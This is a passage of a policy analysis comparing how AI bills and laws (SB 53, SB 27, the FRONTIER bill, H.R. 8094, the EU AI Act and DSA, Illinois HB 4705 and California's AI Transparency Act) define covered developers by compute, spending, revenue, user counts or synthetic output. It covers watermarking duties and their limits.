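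The bill requires both amounts, however, so it misses some companies that ought to be covered. A laboratory could raise $10 billion, spend $6 billion of it over three years, train a model well over the compute threshold and use it only for its own research. With $20 million in revenue, it wouldn't be a large frontier developer, so it wouldn't need a framework or an audit. The public also knows least about a lab like this, because it has no customers. A lab that gives away its model's weights could also stay under the revenue threshold, although anyone could then download the model and retrain it.

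Replacing "both" with "either" would make the definition too broad, because any frontier developer with $50 million in sales over three years would count as large. Dropping the revenue test from the lower tier would be simpler. Another option is to count money raised, as a proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, does. Its measures of size include company valuation, research spending, AI revenue, the number of AI staff and more than $1 billion of capital raised for AI development.

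### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base coverage on the company instead of the model. In their sample text, a covered developer is one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say that a law could count only spending on compute. Since writing the paper, Ball has joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

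They first point to the weaknesses of compute as a test, then to dangers that no test of a single model would find. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet employees, one of whom sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this. Two models can also be dangerous in combination, such as a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has such knowledge.

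They compare AI labs with banks. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, which makes sense because a pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail, so many bank rules depend on the size and type of the institution. A widely used AI system also needs continuous attention, because people keep finding new ways to attack it after release.

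Company tests also avoid some awkward definitions. A law that requires a report on each "new model" has to define when an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require covered companies to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or running. If a lab uses a model above the compute threshold to invent a better design, then trains the next model on a tenth of the compute, a compute rule might miss the second model, but a company test would still cover the lab.

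This argument is stronger than it was in 2025 because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train. A spending test would cover all of a leading lab's models, and the lab couldn't escape it by training more efficiently. Its spending includes staff and failed experiments as well as the final training run, so a cheaper run reduces the total by a much smaller proportion. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for legislators to keep track of.

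### Accounting, affiliates and foreign labs

A company might split its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them exceeds the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this. Banking law, for example, has tests of common control, and labour law can treat connected businesses as a single enterprise. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden increase in subsidiaries would also be easy to spot.

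That deals with the problem of splitting a company, but its costs still have to be labelled. If the same chips serve customers during the day and train models at night, somebody has to decide how much of their cost is research. The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives counts amounts paid or incurred however the company books them, so spreading the cost of a $3 billion chip purchase over several years in the accounts would not change the amount counted. The amounts must still be "attributable to" AI development, training, security and similar work, and the definition has no rule for dividing shared costs.

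The bill's definition of an affiliate is a bigger problem. It covers a company that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another company "through an intermediary". The usual legal wording is "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill would combine a parent with a company it owns through a holding company, but not with a subsidiary it owns directly. A court might well reject this reading because the result is absurd, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

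The spending test is also harder to apply to foreign labs. The bill counts spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", and American lawyers normally take foreign commerce to mean commerce between the United States and other countries. A lab in Shenzhen that sells to Americans but pays local engineers and runs a local data centre could argue that most of its spending doesn't count. Even if it does count, an American official would struggle to check it. A dollar also buys more research where salaries are lower or a government supplies free computing, so the same threshold would tend to catch foreign labs later.

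A big company also has many harmless models, such as spelling checkers, and it would be wasteful to audit each one just because the company is big. SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill avoid this by limiting the safety framework to frontier models, but that brings back the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the company would report on its activities as a whole and could presumably cover a spelling checker in a sentence. Their sample definition also counts only work on broad, adaptable AI, so a carmaker's spending on self-driving software would probably not count towards the $1 billion. It would count under the FRONTIER bill, which includes spending on any kind of artificial intelligence.

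The most damaging objection is that a $1 billion spending threshold would miss a company that could copy a dangerous capability on a $20 million budget two years after the leaders reach it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer, though they maintain that the leading companies will still need their own rules. Spending is a better trigger than compute for a law meant to show the government what the leaders are doing, but it is a bad trigger for a law meant to keep dangerous models away from everyone.

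### SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which comes closer to regulating the company. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the bill is at the start of the process, since the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

SB 27 would apply its main limits to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition and explains that the spending consists of compute and staff pay. The bill has no revenue test, so it could cover a well-funded laboratory that has no customers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

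The bill's duties are much heavier than SB 53's. From 1 April 2027, a covered company could use only a limited share of its computing for frontier research, and it would have to wait before using a new frontier model to speed up that research. The share and the waiting period are not yet specified. A cap on research's share of computing only makes sense for a whole company, so a company trigger fits it well.

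Lifland and colleagues read the bill as counting only research on models above 10^25 operations towards the $1 billion. They worry that a lab could spend $1.6 billion, do $900 million of that work on smaller models, report $700 million and avoid the limits. They also say a covered company could outsource research to start-ups, which could use the company's models without their work counting towards its cap.

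SB 27 and the federal FRONTIER bill both use the term "very large frontier developer", but they define it differently. SB 27 sets the threshold at $1 billion in one year, while the federal bill sets it at $10 billion over three years and also requires $5 billion in revenue and a much larger training run. If both passed in their present form, lawyers would have to specify which definition they meant.

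### Three companies

Three invented companies show how much the choice of test affects which companies a law covers. They are a research lab that sells almost nothing, a retailer that has trained one big model as a shopping assistant, and a chatbot company that is one of the market leaders and trains its models very efficiently. The 12-month figures are for the last calendar year, and all the AI spending is on general-purpose models.

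| | Research lab | Retailer | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Cost of that run at $1.50 per chip-hour | $126 million | $93 million | $67 million |
| Revenue, 12 months | $15 million | $40 billion | $3 billion |
| Revenue, 36 months | $20 million | $115 billion | $5.5 billion |
| AI development spending, 12 months | $1.5 billion | $250 million | $5 billion |
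| AI development spending, 36 months | $2.4 billion | $600 million | $11 billion |

The tests then sort them like this:

| Test | Research lab | Retailer | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, first text | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Not covered |
| FRONTIER bill | Frontier developer, but not large | Frontier developer, but not large | Not covered |
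| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 27 | Covered, if over $1 billion of the year's spending went on models above 10^25 | Not covered | Covered, on the same condition |

Under the state laws, the retailer has the heaviest duties of the three because its grocery sales give it high revenue. The research lab spends six times as much on AI and has a bigger model, but it only has to file the short report and incident reports.

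The chatbot company already passes both money tests for the top tier of the FRONTIER bill, but it has no duties because the bill also has a compute test, and the company's largest training run is 20% short of the threshold of 10^26 operations. After a single run above that threshold, an outside assessor would have to report on the company every six months. A company in that position has a strong reason to keep its training runs just below the threshold.

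## Counting users: what reach measures and what it misses

A chatbot company can stay under a compute threshold of 10^26 operations by limiting its training runs, without losing customers. A user threshold is harder to avoid, because the company would have to turn people away. Counting users can therefore cover popular, efficiently trained models that a compute threshold misses.

User numbers also track some harms better than training compute does. Suppose a chatbot gives one user in 10,000 dangerously wrong medical advice each month. With 30,000 users, three people get such advice, and with 10 million, 1,000 do, however much compute went into the model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which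 excludes people who only read something it wrote. The study also describes harms that build up slowly. A slight political slant, or a habit of repeating gender stereotypes, may hardly matter in one conversation but can gradually change what a whole society believes, even if the model isn't especially capable. Röttger and colleagues think such harm is almost certainly happening already, though they don't expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe.

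### From 30,000 users to 10 million

Members of Congress have introduced two versions of a bill that relies on reach, but neither has passed. Both would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, require companies to disclose information such as their training data sources, test results and models' known limitations. The sponsors of the later version worry about biased answers affecting loans, housing and medical decisions, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026).

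The earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), applied to anyone offering a foundation model with more than 30,000 monthly users or more than 100,000 monthly "output instances". A provider would usually have reached the output threshold first, since 30,000 people generate 100,000 answers a month if they ask an average of just over three questions each. A single program sending one question every 25 seconds would also have reached it.

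The 2023 bill was narrower than one would expect from those numbers, because having many users did not by itself make a model a foundation model. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that could pose a "serious risk" to security, the economy or public health.

In the March 2026 version, H.R. 8094, the U.S. House of Representatives text moves dangerous performance out of the definition and into a list of triggers. A company is covered if it offers a foundation model that meets any one of these:

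- high performance, or the potential for it after easy modification, at tasks that could pose a "significant risk" to security, the economy, consumer protection, civil rights or public health
- more than 10 million monthly users
- more than 10 million monthly downloads, if people typically download the model once each to use it
- more than 10^26 training operations

The new bill covers some models that the old one didn't, even though its user threshold is 333 times higher. In 2023 a model had to be both risky and widely used to be covered, and now either is enough. The hypothetical models below all took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and have few downloads.

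| Model | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, 50,000 users | Covered | Covered, for its performance |
| Risky, one customer sending 300 requests a month | Not covered | Covered, for its performance |
| Not risky, 50 million users | Not covered | Covered, for its users |
| Not risky, 50,000 users | Not covered | Not covered |

The change makes sense for a consumer protection bill, because a model that could never help with a weapon may still give millions of people bad advice about mortgages. But the new danger trigger is very broad. A model good at screening loan applications could pose a significant risk to civil rights, and most capable chatbots can do that sort of work. If the FTC interpreted the trigger broadly, the number of users would hardly matter. A company might not realise the trigger applied to it, so the FTC would have to give it at least fourteen days' notice before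 taking enforcement action.

The FTC could raise or lower the figures for users, downloads and compute by regulation, whereas the FRONTIER bill would only allow its thresholds to be raised. The sentence that gives the FTC this power also lets it update "the number of monthly output instances" in the first trigger. The sponsors left that phrase in from the 2023 version, when the first trigger was an output count. The first trigger is now the danger test, which contains no number. A court would probably treat the phrase as a harmless mistake.

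A clause in both bills could cause more trouble. It provides that a model is still a foundation model even if it comes with technical safeguards against unsafe uses. In the 2023 bill, this stopped a company from arguing that its filters took a dangerous model outside the definition by making it safe. The 2026 definition no longer mentions danger, so the clause does very little there, and the sponsors didn't attach it to the danger trigger. A company could now argue that its model, as customers receive it, doesn't "exhibit" the risky performance. The words "could be easily modified" defeat that argument only if the filters are easy to remove.

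### Whose users count

Both bills also count the "users of second party entities that use such model". Neither bill defines "second party entity", but the term evidently means a company that builds a product on someone else's model.

Suppose a developer's own app has 6 million monthly users. The developer also sells access to its model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It has 4,000 API customers, one of which runs a homework app with 5 million pupils. If only direct customers count, the developer has 6,004,000 users, well under the 2026 threshold. Counting the pupils brings the total to about 11 million, which is over the threshold. Without the clause that counts these indirect users, a developer that sold only to businesses could supply the model behind half the country's chatbots and report only a few thousand users.

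The bill, though, counts the 10 million users by model, and it covers any company that "provides use of or services from" that model. Read literally, this includes a start-up that builds a recipe app on a popular model and has 200 customers. The sponsors can't have wanted to regulate the recipe app heavily, since the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises that the bill will protect small deployers. But a company that builds on a covered model would only have to link to the original developer's disclosures, provided those comply with the rules, and report significant changes to the model. A small business would also get three months without penalties. Still, it would be simpler to count each company's users separately, including both its direct users and its customers' users.

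Once a company is covered, it must provide information about "each foundation model" it offers. One popular chatbot therefore extends the requirement to the company's less popular models, so in practice the user count determines which companies are covered rather than which models. The bill directs the FTC to write rules for the period before commercial release, when a new model has no users. Those rules could apply to an established company that has another popular model, but not to a newcomer preparing its first model.

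### The EU's 10,000 businesses

User numbers have a smaller role in the EU's AI Act, where they are two of the criteria for designating a model below 10^25 operations. Annex XIII gives no figure for end-users, but a model is presumed to have high reach once a company has "made available" the model to 10,000 registered business users.

The threshold of 10,000 European business customers is easy to meet because the businesses don't have to use the model. A cloud company would presumably meet it as soon as it added a model to a catalogue open to that many of them. The number is tolerable because the presumption covers only one criterion, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment.

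It is less clear whether reach alone could justify designation. The Act's preamble treats a significant market impact "due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. A developer whose model is popular but not highly capable would rely on the article, which is binding. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to consider reach alongside other criteria, and suggest that it should start to matter when a model has millions of users.

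### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. That is roughly a tenth of the EU's population, and Article 33, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, lets the Commission reset the threshold to 10% if the population changes enough.

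On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the duties that come with this status, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to elections, minors, mental health and public security. It must also submit to yearly independent audits.

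OpenAI had passed the threshold long before. Its EU count, which covers only ChatGPT's search feature, rose from 11.2 million in October 2024 to 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. On 22 October 2025 the company published a figure of 120.4 million, nearly three times the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The designation followed ten months later, and the duties will apply more than fourteen months after that figure was published.

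The delay arose mainly because the Commission had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine before the number of users could matter. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT often answers without searching anything. GDN Online quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that language models might fall under the law on a "case-by-case basis". The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web.

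Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that people who use the search feature are only a portion of ChatGPT's EU users. The designation decision doesn't appear to distinguish between the product's functions, so it is uncertain how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. They see a case for treating chat as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, a teenager's long conversation about self-harm may fall outside the duties even though the same teenager's search for a train timetable is covered.

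The DSA also differs from H.R. 8094 in counting users by service, so the total stays the same when OpenAI replaces the underlying model. If another company builds its own search product on an OpenAI model, that product's users count towards the other company's total.

### A million users in Illinois

As introduced, Illinois bill HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for catastrophic risk and a user count for harm to children. A "covered chatbot" holds humanlike conversations using a foundation model, is likely to attract minors and has at least 1 million monthly active users. A provider in Illinois with such a chatbot and at least $25 million in annual revenue would have to publish a child protection plan and report within 15 days any death or injury of a child caused by the chatbot's behaviour.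 California's AI Transparency Act originally used a similar user threshold for a different purpose.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, because a model too small to meet any compute threshold can still produce output that encourages a lonely fourteen-year-old to self-harm.

The drafting undoes much of this. The bill defines a child safety risk as one from "a frontier developer's foundation model" in a chatbot that the same developer operates. Suppose a companion app has 3 million users, many of them teenagers, and runs on a model its owner licensed from someone else. The app meets the user test, so its owner would have to publish a plan for managing child safety risks. But unless the owner is also a frontier developer, none of the app's risks fit the definition, and a child's death wouldn't be a reportable incident. Deleting the references to frontier developers would fix this.

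The bill would let the attorney general use regulations to update the definition of a large chatbot provider, which contains the revenue test, but not the definitions of a covered chatbot or a child safety risk. The million-user figure would therefore stay until legislators changed it.

### Accounts, visitors and API customers

Neither H.R. 8094 nor HB 4705 specifies how to count users or whether to include people outside the United States or Illinois. "Monthly" could mean the average over a year or the count in one unusually busy month.

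The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) provides non-binding staff guidance on counting users under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under this guidance, visitors count even if they never log in. Someone who uses a service on a phone and a laptop should count once where possible, and companies may leave out bots if they can identify them. Users of a search engine count only if they submit a query and see results.

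The guidance also forbids companies from tracking people just to avoid counting them twice. This protects privacy, but a person who logs in at work and then visits anonymously from home will probably count as two users.

Even the Commission has struggled to produce user figures that survive in court. It charges very large services a yearly fee based partly on their user numbers. According to the General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), it relied on two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, for TikTok's 2023 fee. In September 2025 the court annulled the fee decisions for TikTok and Meta because the Commission had attached its counting method to individual decisions instead of setting it in a delegated act, a more formal kind of regulation. The court did not find that the companies owed nothing, according to a press release, the Court of Justice of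 the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in August that companies still lacked a clear method, and that this could decide whether smaller and hybrid services cross the 45 million threshold.

Counting the users of a model is harder than counting the users of a website, because several companies may offer the same model. Röttger and colleagues propose that each company offering access should report three monthly totals for each model:

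- registered users of its apps and websites
- internet addresses, for visitors who don't register
- API customers

Each total would include only users who send more than a minimum number of requests, so someone who tries a chatbot once wouldn't count. The regulator would add up the totals. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold of a few thousand users would require hundreds of companies to report.

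In the homework example, the developer would report its 6 million app users and 4,000 API customers, and the homework company would report its 5 million pupils, so the regulator would see about 11 million users. H.R. 8094 has no equivalent arrangement. It makes the developer responsible for a total that includes the pupils, but doesn't require the homework company to tell the developer how many there are. A developer could require the figure in its contracts, though customers may be reluctant to reveal it to a supplier that also competes with them.

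The figure of 11 million will also include some people twice. If 1.5 million pupils use the developer's own app as well, the model has 9.5 million distinct users and is below the threshold. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. That seems right for a model with 80 million users, but not for one this close to the threshold.

### Downloads and open weights

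Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't see who uses it. The number of downloads can be far from the number of users, since a hosting company might download the file once and serve a million people, while automated software at another company downloads it every night for a single engineer. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts for this reason. They add that nobody can tell from download counts how many users are in the EU, or when people stop using a model. Surveys are unreliable too, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

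H.R. 8094 avoids the worst errors of measuring reach by downloads because it counts them only if people typically download a model once each. That suits a small model that runs on a phone. For a large open-weight model that most people use through hosting companies, the bill would have to rely on its count of users instead, and someone would need to collect figures from every host.

The bill then exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. If releasing the weights is enough, the exemption removes nearly every model that the download trigger could cover. It removes far fewer if the developer must also publish its training data and code. The second reading fits a transparency bill better, because a developer that has published its data has already disclosed much of what the FTC would ask for.

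### The thresholds and today's user numbers

The biggest companies are so far above most of these thresholds that the exact number makes little difference to them. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. Those totals are about 120 and 100 times the threshold in H.R. 8094. They cover whole products or companies, while the bill counts users for each model. Even so, a model that only 1% of OpenAI's users tried would have 12 million users, which is still above the threshold.

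ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. That is more than four times the DSA threshold.

The choice of number matters more for mid-sized companies. A specialist legal chatbot with 60,000 users would have met the 2023 bill's user test but falls far short of the newer one. A companion app with 3 million users meets the Illinois test but not the federal one, though its users may spend hours a day with it. None of these counts distinguishes someone who asks one question a month from someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

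### Before release and inside the lab

A developer can't predict a model's popularity the way it can plan its training compute. ChatGPT search took about a year to go from 11.2 million EU users to more than 120 million. Some duties can start late. A summary of training data is still useful three months after release, and so is a warning that a model gives unreliable answers about medicines. Tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons need to happen earlier, because one malicious user is enough to cause harm, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

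User counts work least well for models that a lab uses only internally. A lab might let 2,000 employees use its most capable model for research and release only a weaker one. Adding a compute trigger doesn't help under H.R. 8094, because all four of the bill's triggers apply only to models that a company provides to others. The lab could train its internal model using 10^27 operations without having to disclose anything about it, even if its public chatbot had 500 million users.

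The duties also have to suit the reason a model is covered. Röttger and colleagues compared the risks that come from a model's reach with the third draft of the EU's code of practice for models with systemic risk. The draft singled out four risks, all from advanced capabilities, and treated discrimination and harm to democratic processes as secondary. They concluded that most duties were general enough to cover bias too. But some, such as protecting the weights from theft, would do little for the users of a popular chatbot with mediocre capabilities and a political slant.

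## Output-disclosure rules: defining a system by what it produces

A count of a system's users leaves out people who only see its output. One person can use an obscure video generator to fake a mayor taking a bribe, and two million people can see the video by evening. The generator's training compute and user numbers are poor measures of that kind of harm. Some laws therefore cover any system that generates synthetic content, whatever its size, and impose a disclosure duty for each item it produces.

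California's AI Transparency Act is the main American example. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the current text, which defines a generative AI system as AI that can generate "derived synthetic content, including text, images, video, and audio" resembling its training data. The definition does not depend on compute, and it easily covers a small voice-cloning program or a music generator, which the European Commission considers too narrow to be a general-purpose model. But the Act applies only to systems that are "publicly accessible" in California, so, like H.R. 8094, it excludes models that a lab uses only internally.

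### The million-user threshold

The Act began as SB 942, a bill by State Senator Josh Becker. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the March 2024 version covered businesses whose systems had averaged more than 1 million monthly visitors or users over the previous 12 months. Amendments in June dropped the averaging period. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) that September.

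A second law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The National Law Review explains that this aligned California with the EU's transparency rules. AB 853 also gave duties to three more groups:

- From January 2027, large online platforms must look for origin data in what people post, show users whether there is any, and not knowingly strip it out. These are social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users.
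- From the same date, sites that offer generative systems for download must not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required marks.
- Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in similar marks for genuine recordings, on devices they first produce for sale from January 2028.

These additions followed a plan in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) to label everything AI generates "fake", label everything cameras record "real", and make social media display the labels. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) described the goal as "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial".

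The Act took effect on 2 August 2026. On 30 September, 59 days later, the governor signed SB 1000, which immediately removed the million-user threshold (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The bill kept the separate threshold of 2 million users for platforms, which makes some sense because a platform's user count does indicate how many people might see a fake.

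### Why it went, and what critics expected

Under the threshold, someone could download an open-weight image generator, alter it and publish the result without any duty to mark its pictures, as long as the new version had too few users to meet it. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) gives this as the reason for removing the threshold. Becker added that current marking standards cost little to implement compared with developing a model.

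Those two reasons are in tension. Marking costs little compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. But somebody who fine-tunes a free image generator over a weekend may have spent only $50, so adding the marks and keeping them working could be most of the effort for the people the committee was worried about.

A blog post from August 2026, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, opposed removing the threshold. It estimated that the threshold had covered perhaps a dozen companies, all with compliance departments. It argued that without the threshold, anyone who posts a modified image generator that a person in Sacramento can download must meet every duty in the Act. The one relief it found for small developers is that they can send users to another company's checking tool instead of running their own.

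The penalty doesn't depend on size either: it is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A hobbyist who leaves a non-compliant voice generator online for 30 days could owe $150,000. A full year at that rate would come to about $1.8 million, a negligible sum for one of the largest technology companies. In *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations said the wider definition might lead to more court cases, but it couldn't estimate how many.

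The blog post's best objection concerns open weights. The Act requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but anyone who has the model file can delete the step that adds them, which the post estimates would take an afternoon. Either the Act makes it illegal to publish open-weight generators in California, or the words "to the extent it is technically feasible" excuse their developers from making the marks hard to remove. The second reading seems much more likely, since those words come first and apply to the whole marking duty. On that reading, the Act does the least about open-weight systems, which are the easiest to alter.

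Somebody who removes the marking step and keeps the altered program private isn't covered, because that program isn't publicly accessible. A separate law signed on the same day bans deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), but preventing a program from adding a watermark may not count as deleting one.

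### What a provider has to do

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded high street. Under the Act as amended, this is what the company behind the generator has to arrange:

1. The generator embeds a latent disclosure in the picture, which is information that software can read and people don't see. It gives the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the picture or altered an existing one.
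2. If all that doesn't fit, the picture can carry a link to a permanent web page instead. The Assembly committee pointed out in 2024 that a generator could repeat a short link many times across an image, so that some copies would survive cropping.
3. The disclosure has to be very hard to remove and has to follow widely recognised industry standards.
4. The company offers a free verification tool. Anyone can upload the picture or paste its web address, and the tool reports what the disclosure contains. It must not reveal personal information unless the person concerned has agreed.

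The tool only has to recognise its own company's output, which is far easier than spotting AI content in general. The company can look for its own mark or keep a record of everything its system has made. One large general-purpose detector, by contrast, judged parts of the US Constitution highly likely to be AI-generated, according to a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But a person looking at the flooded street may not know which company's tool to try. Trying them all was tedious with a dozen companies and would be hopeless with thousands, so much now depends on companies using the same standard, which would let one tool read all their marks.

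A system doesn't have to mark a "minor modification", which includes cropping, resizing, sharpening, changing brightness or colour, and removing background noise. This exempts ordinary photo editing, although cropping a second person out of a picture can reverse its meaning. It also means a generator no longer has to mark a file it has hardly changed, which helps with a trick described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Someone feeds a genuine video into a generator, gets it back unchanged except for an AI mark, and posts it to discredit the original.

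Disability Rights California told the Assembly committee that marking AI voices used by people who can't speak could present their own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. Legislators exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology, but only until 2029. From then on, each disclosure must state whether the system is assistive technology, which could reveal a disability, as the group feared. TechNet, a technology industry group, asked for an exemption for sales to businesses but didn't get one.

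### Why text is in the definition but not in the duties

A company whose chatbot writes only text is a covered provider but has nothing to mark, because the marking duty lists only images, video and audio. The March 2024 bill would have required a visible notice on text and a tool for checking it. TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) objected that no program could watermark text, which was an overstatement, since researchers had already published methods that steer a model's choice of words into a pattern that software can detect. These marks are fragile, though, because a short email has only a few dozen words in which to hide a pattern, compared with millions of pixel values in an image, and rewriting the words destroys the pattern.

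The Assembly committee accepted that marking text was "not yet feasible at scale", and the final bill left text out of the duties. Its definition of generative AI therefore did not need to exclude text. California's law on training data, AB 2013, defines generative AI in nearly the same words, but in that law the inclusion of text matters.

Removing the threshold made the mismatch more awkward. Every covered provider must offer a tool for checking images, video and audio. Read literally, this applies even to a start-up whose chatbot writes only recipes, though its tool would never identify an image as the start-up's own. An attorney general is unlikely to sue over that. The more serious consequence is that a scammer's cloned voice should carry a mark, but an AI-written follow-up email won't.

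### The visible label

Becker's first version of SB 942 required a visible label on most AI-generated content. The enacted version only required companies to offer users the option of adding one, and SB 1000 removed that option.

Becker argued that visible labels encourage people to assume that anything without one is genuine. Labels are also easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, told the Senate committee about a report that offenders label real images of child abuse as AI-generated in the hope that investigators will look at other cases first. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy replied that a visible label remains the quickest way for an ordinary person to learn where a picture came from. It noted that Washington state had just adopted a similar law that kept the option of a visible label.

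The Senate committee's analysis cites no experiment on how labels affect what people believe, so it gave legislators no figures on how many viewers notice a label or make the mistake that worried Becker. An optional label was unlikely to stop deliberate fakes, because the people making them would leave it off. Dropping the label matters more for people who share AI pictures honestly. Until the platform duties begin in January 2027, a Californian who sees the picture of the flooded street has to become suspicious, guess which company's system made it and upload it to a tool.

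### Whether the marks survive

A hidden mark is useless if it disappears before anyone checks it. The leading standard, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The record is tied to the exact bytes of the file, so cropping the picture or saving it in another format breaks the link. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people preserve video evidence, explained this problem in a letter to Becker. It had reviewed records on major platforms and found this to be one of the most common ways origin data gets lost, but it gave no percentages.

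WITNESS asked for an amendment requiring a system that crops or converts a marked file to write a new record linked to the old one, but the enacted text doesn't include it. California therefore requires a mark that is extraordinarily difficult to remove and works with industry standards, even though marks made under the dominant standard don't survive cropping.

A watermark hidden in the pixels can last longer because it doesn't depend on the file's exact bytes, but it isn't secure either. Arguing against the bill in 2024, TechNet told legislators that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every watermarking method then available and had also added fake marks to images. The Assembly committee, which was not arguing against the bill, also thought screenshots and file compression could remove watermarks relatively easily. The committee's 2026 analysis repeats that passage from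 2024 almost word for word, including the statement that watermarking "is in its infancy", so it is weak evidence of how robust the newest methods are.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether marks survive. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 pictures on a platform come from AI, 90% of those are marked when they are made, and 60% of the marks survive until someone posts the picture. The platform then finds 162 marked pictures. A surviving mark is good evidence that AI made the picture, unless somebody forged it. But 138 of the 838 unmarked pictures also come from AI, so a missing mark lowers the chance that AI made a picture only from 30% to about 16%, which isn't enough to treat the picture as real.

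### The EU and China

California and the EU were in contact as they developed their rules. Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, reports that Becker worked with EU lawmakers and that both sets of rules took effect on the same weekend in August 2026. The July 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act kept that general start date.

The EU's version is Article 50 of the AI Act, and it covers text. Companies that provide generative systems must mark synthetic output in machine-readable form. The preamble, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted at length, mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints, alone or in combination. It requires these techniques to be reliable and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". A developer can build the marking into the model, which saves work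 for companies that build products on it. Standard editing functions are exempt, much as minor modifications are in California.

The EU also places duties on people and companies that use these systems professionally. If they publish a deepfake (a picture, recording or video that would falsely seem authentic), they must disclose that AI made or altered it. California's Act does not require this of the person who posts the fake.

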